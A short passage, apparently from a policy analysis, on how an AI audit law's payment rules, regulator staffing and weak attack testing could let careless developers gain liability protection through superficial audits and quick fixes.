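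The signed law also lets auditors accept payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious kind of corruption, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

As the Booster experiment showed, a regulator would need staff who could tell a strong attack from a weak one. They would also need to keep the tests up to date. Governments have some people with these skills, but AI companies compete to hire them and can usually pay more.

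If the regulator accepted poor tests, developers would pay for audits that did little to make their models safer. A careless developer could pass the audit, make a quick fix after the first notice and qualify for protection. The rule would then be almost the same as a safe harbor for anyone who makes a fix. In the earlier worked example, that kind of safe harbor led the developer to neglect care that full liability would have encouraged.
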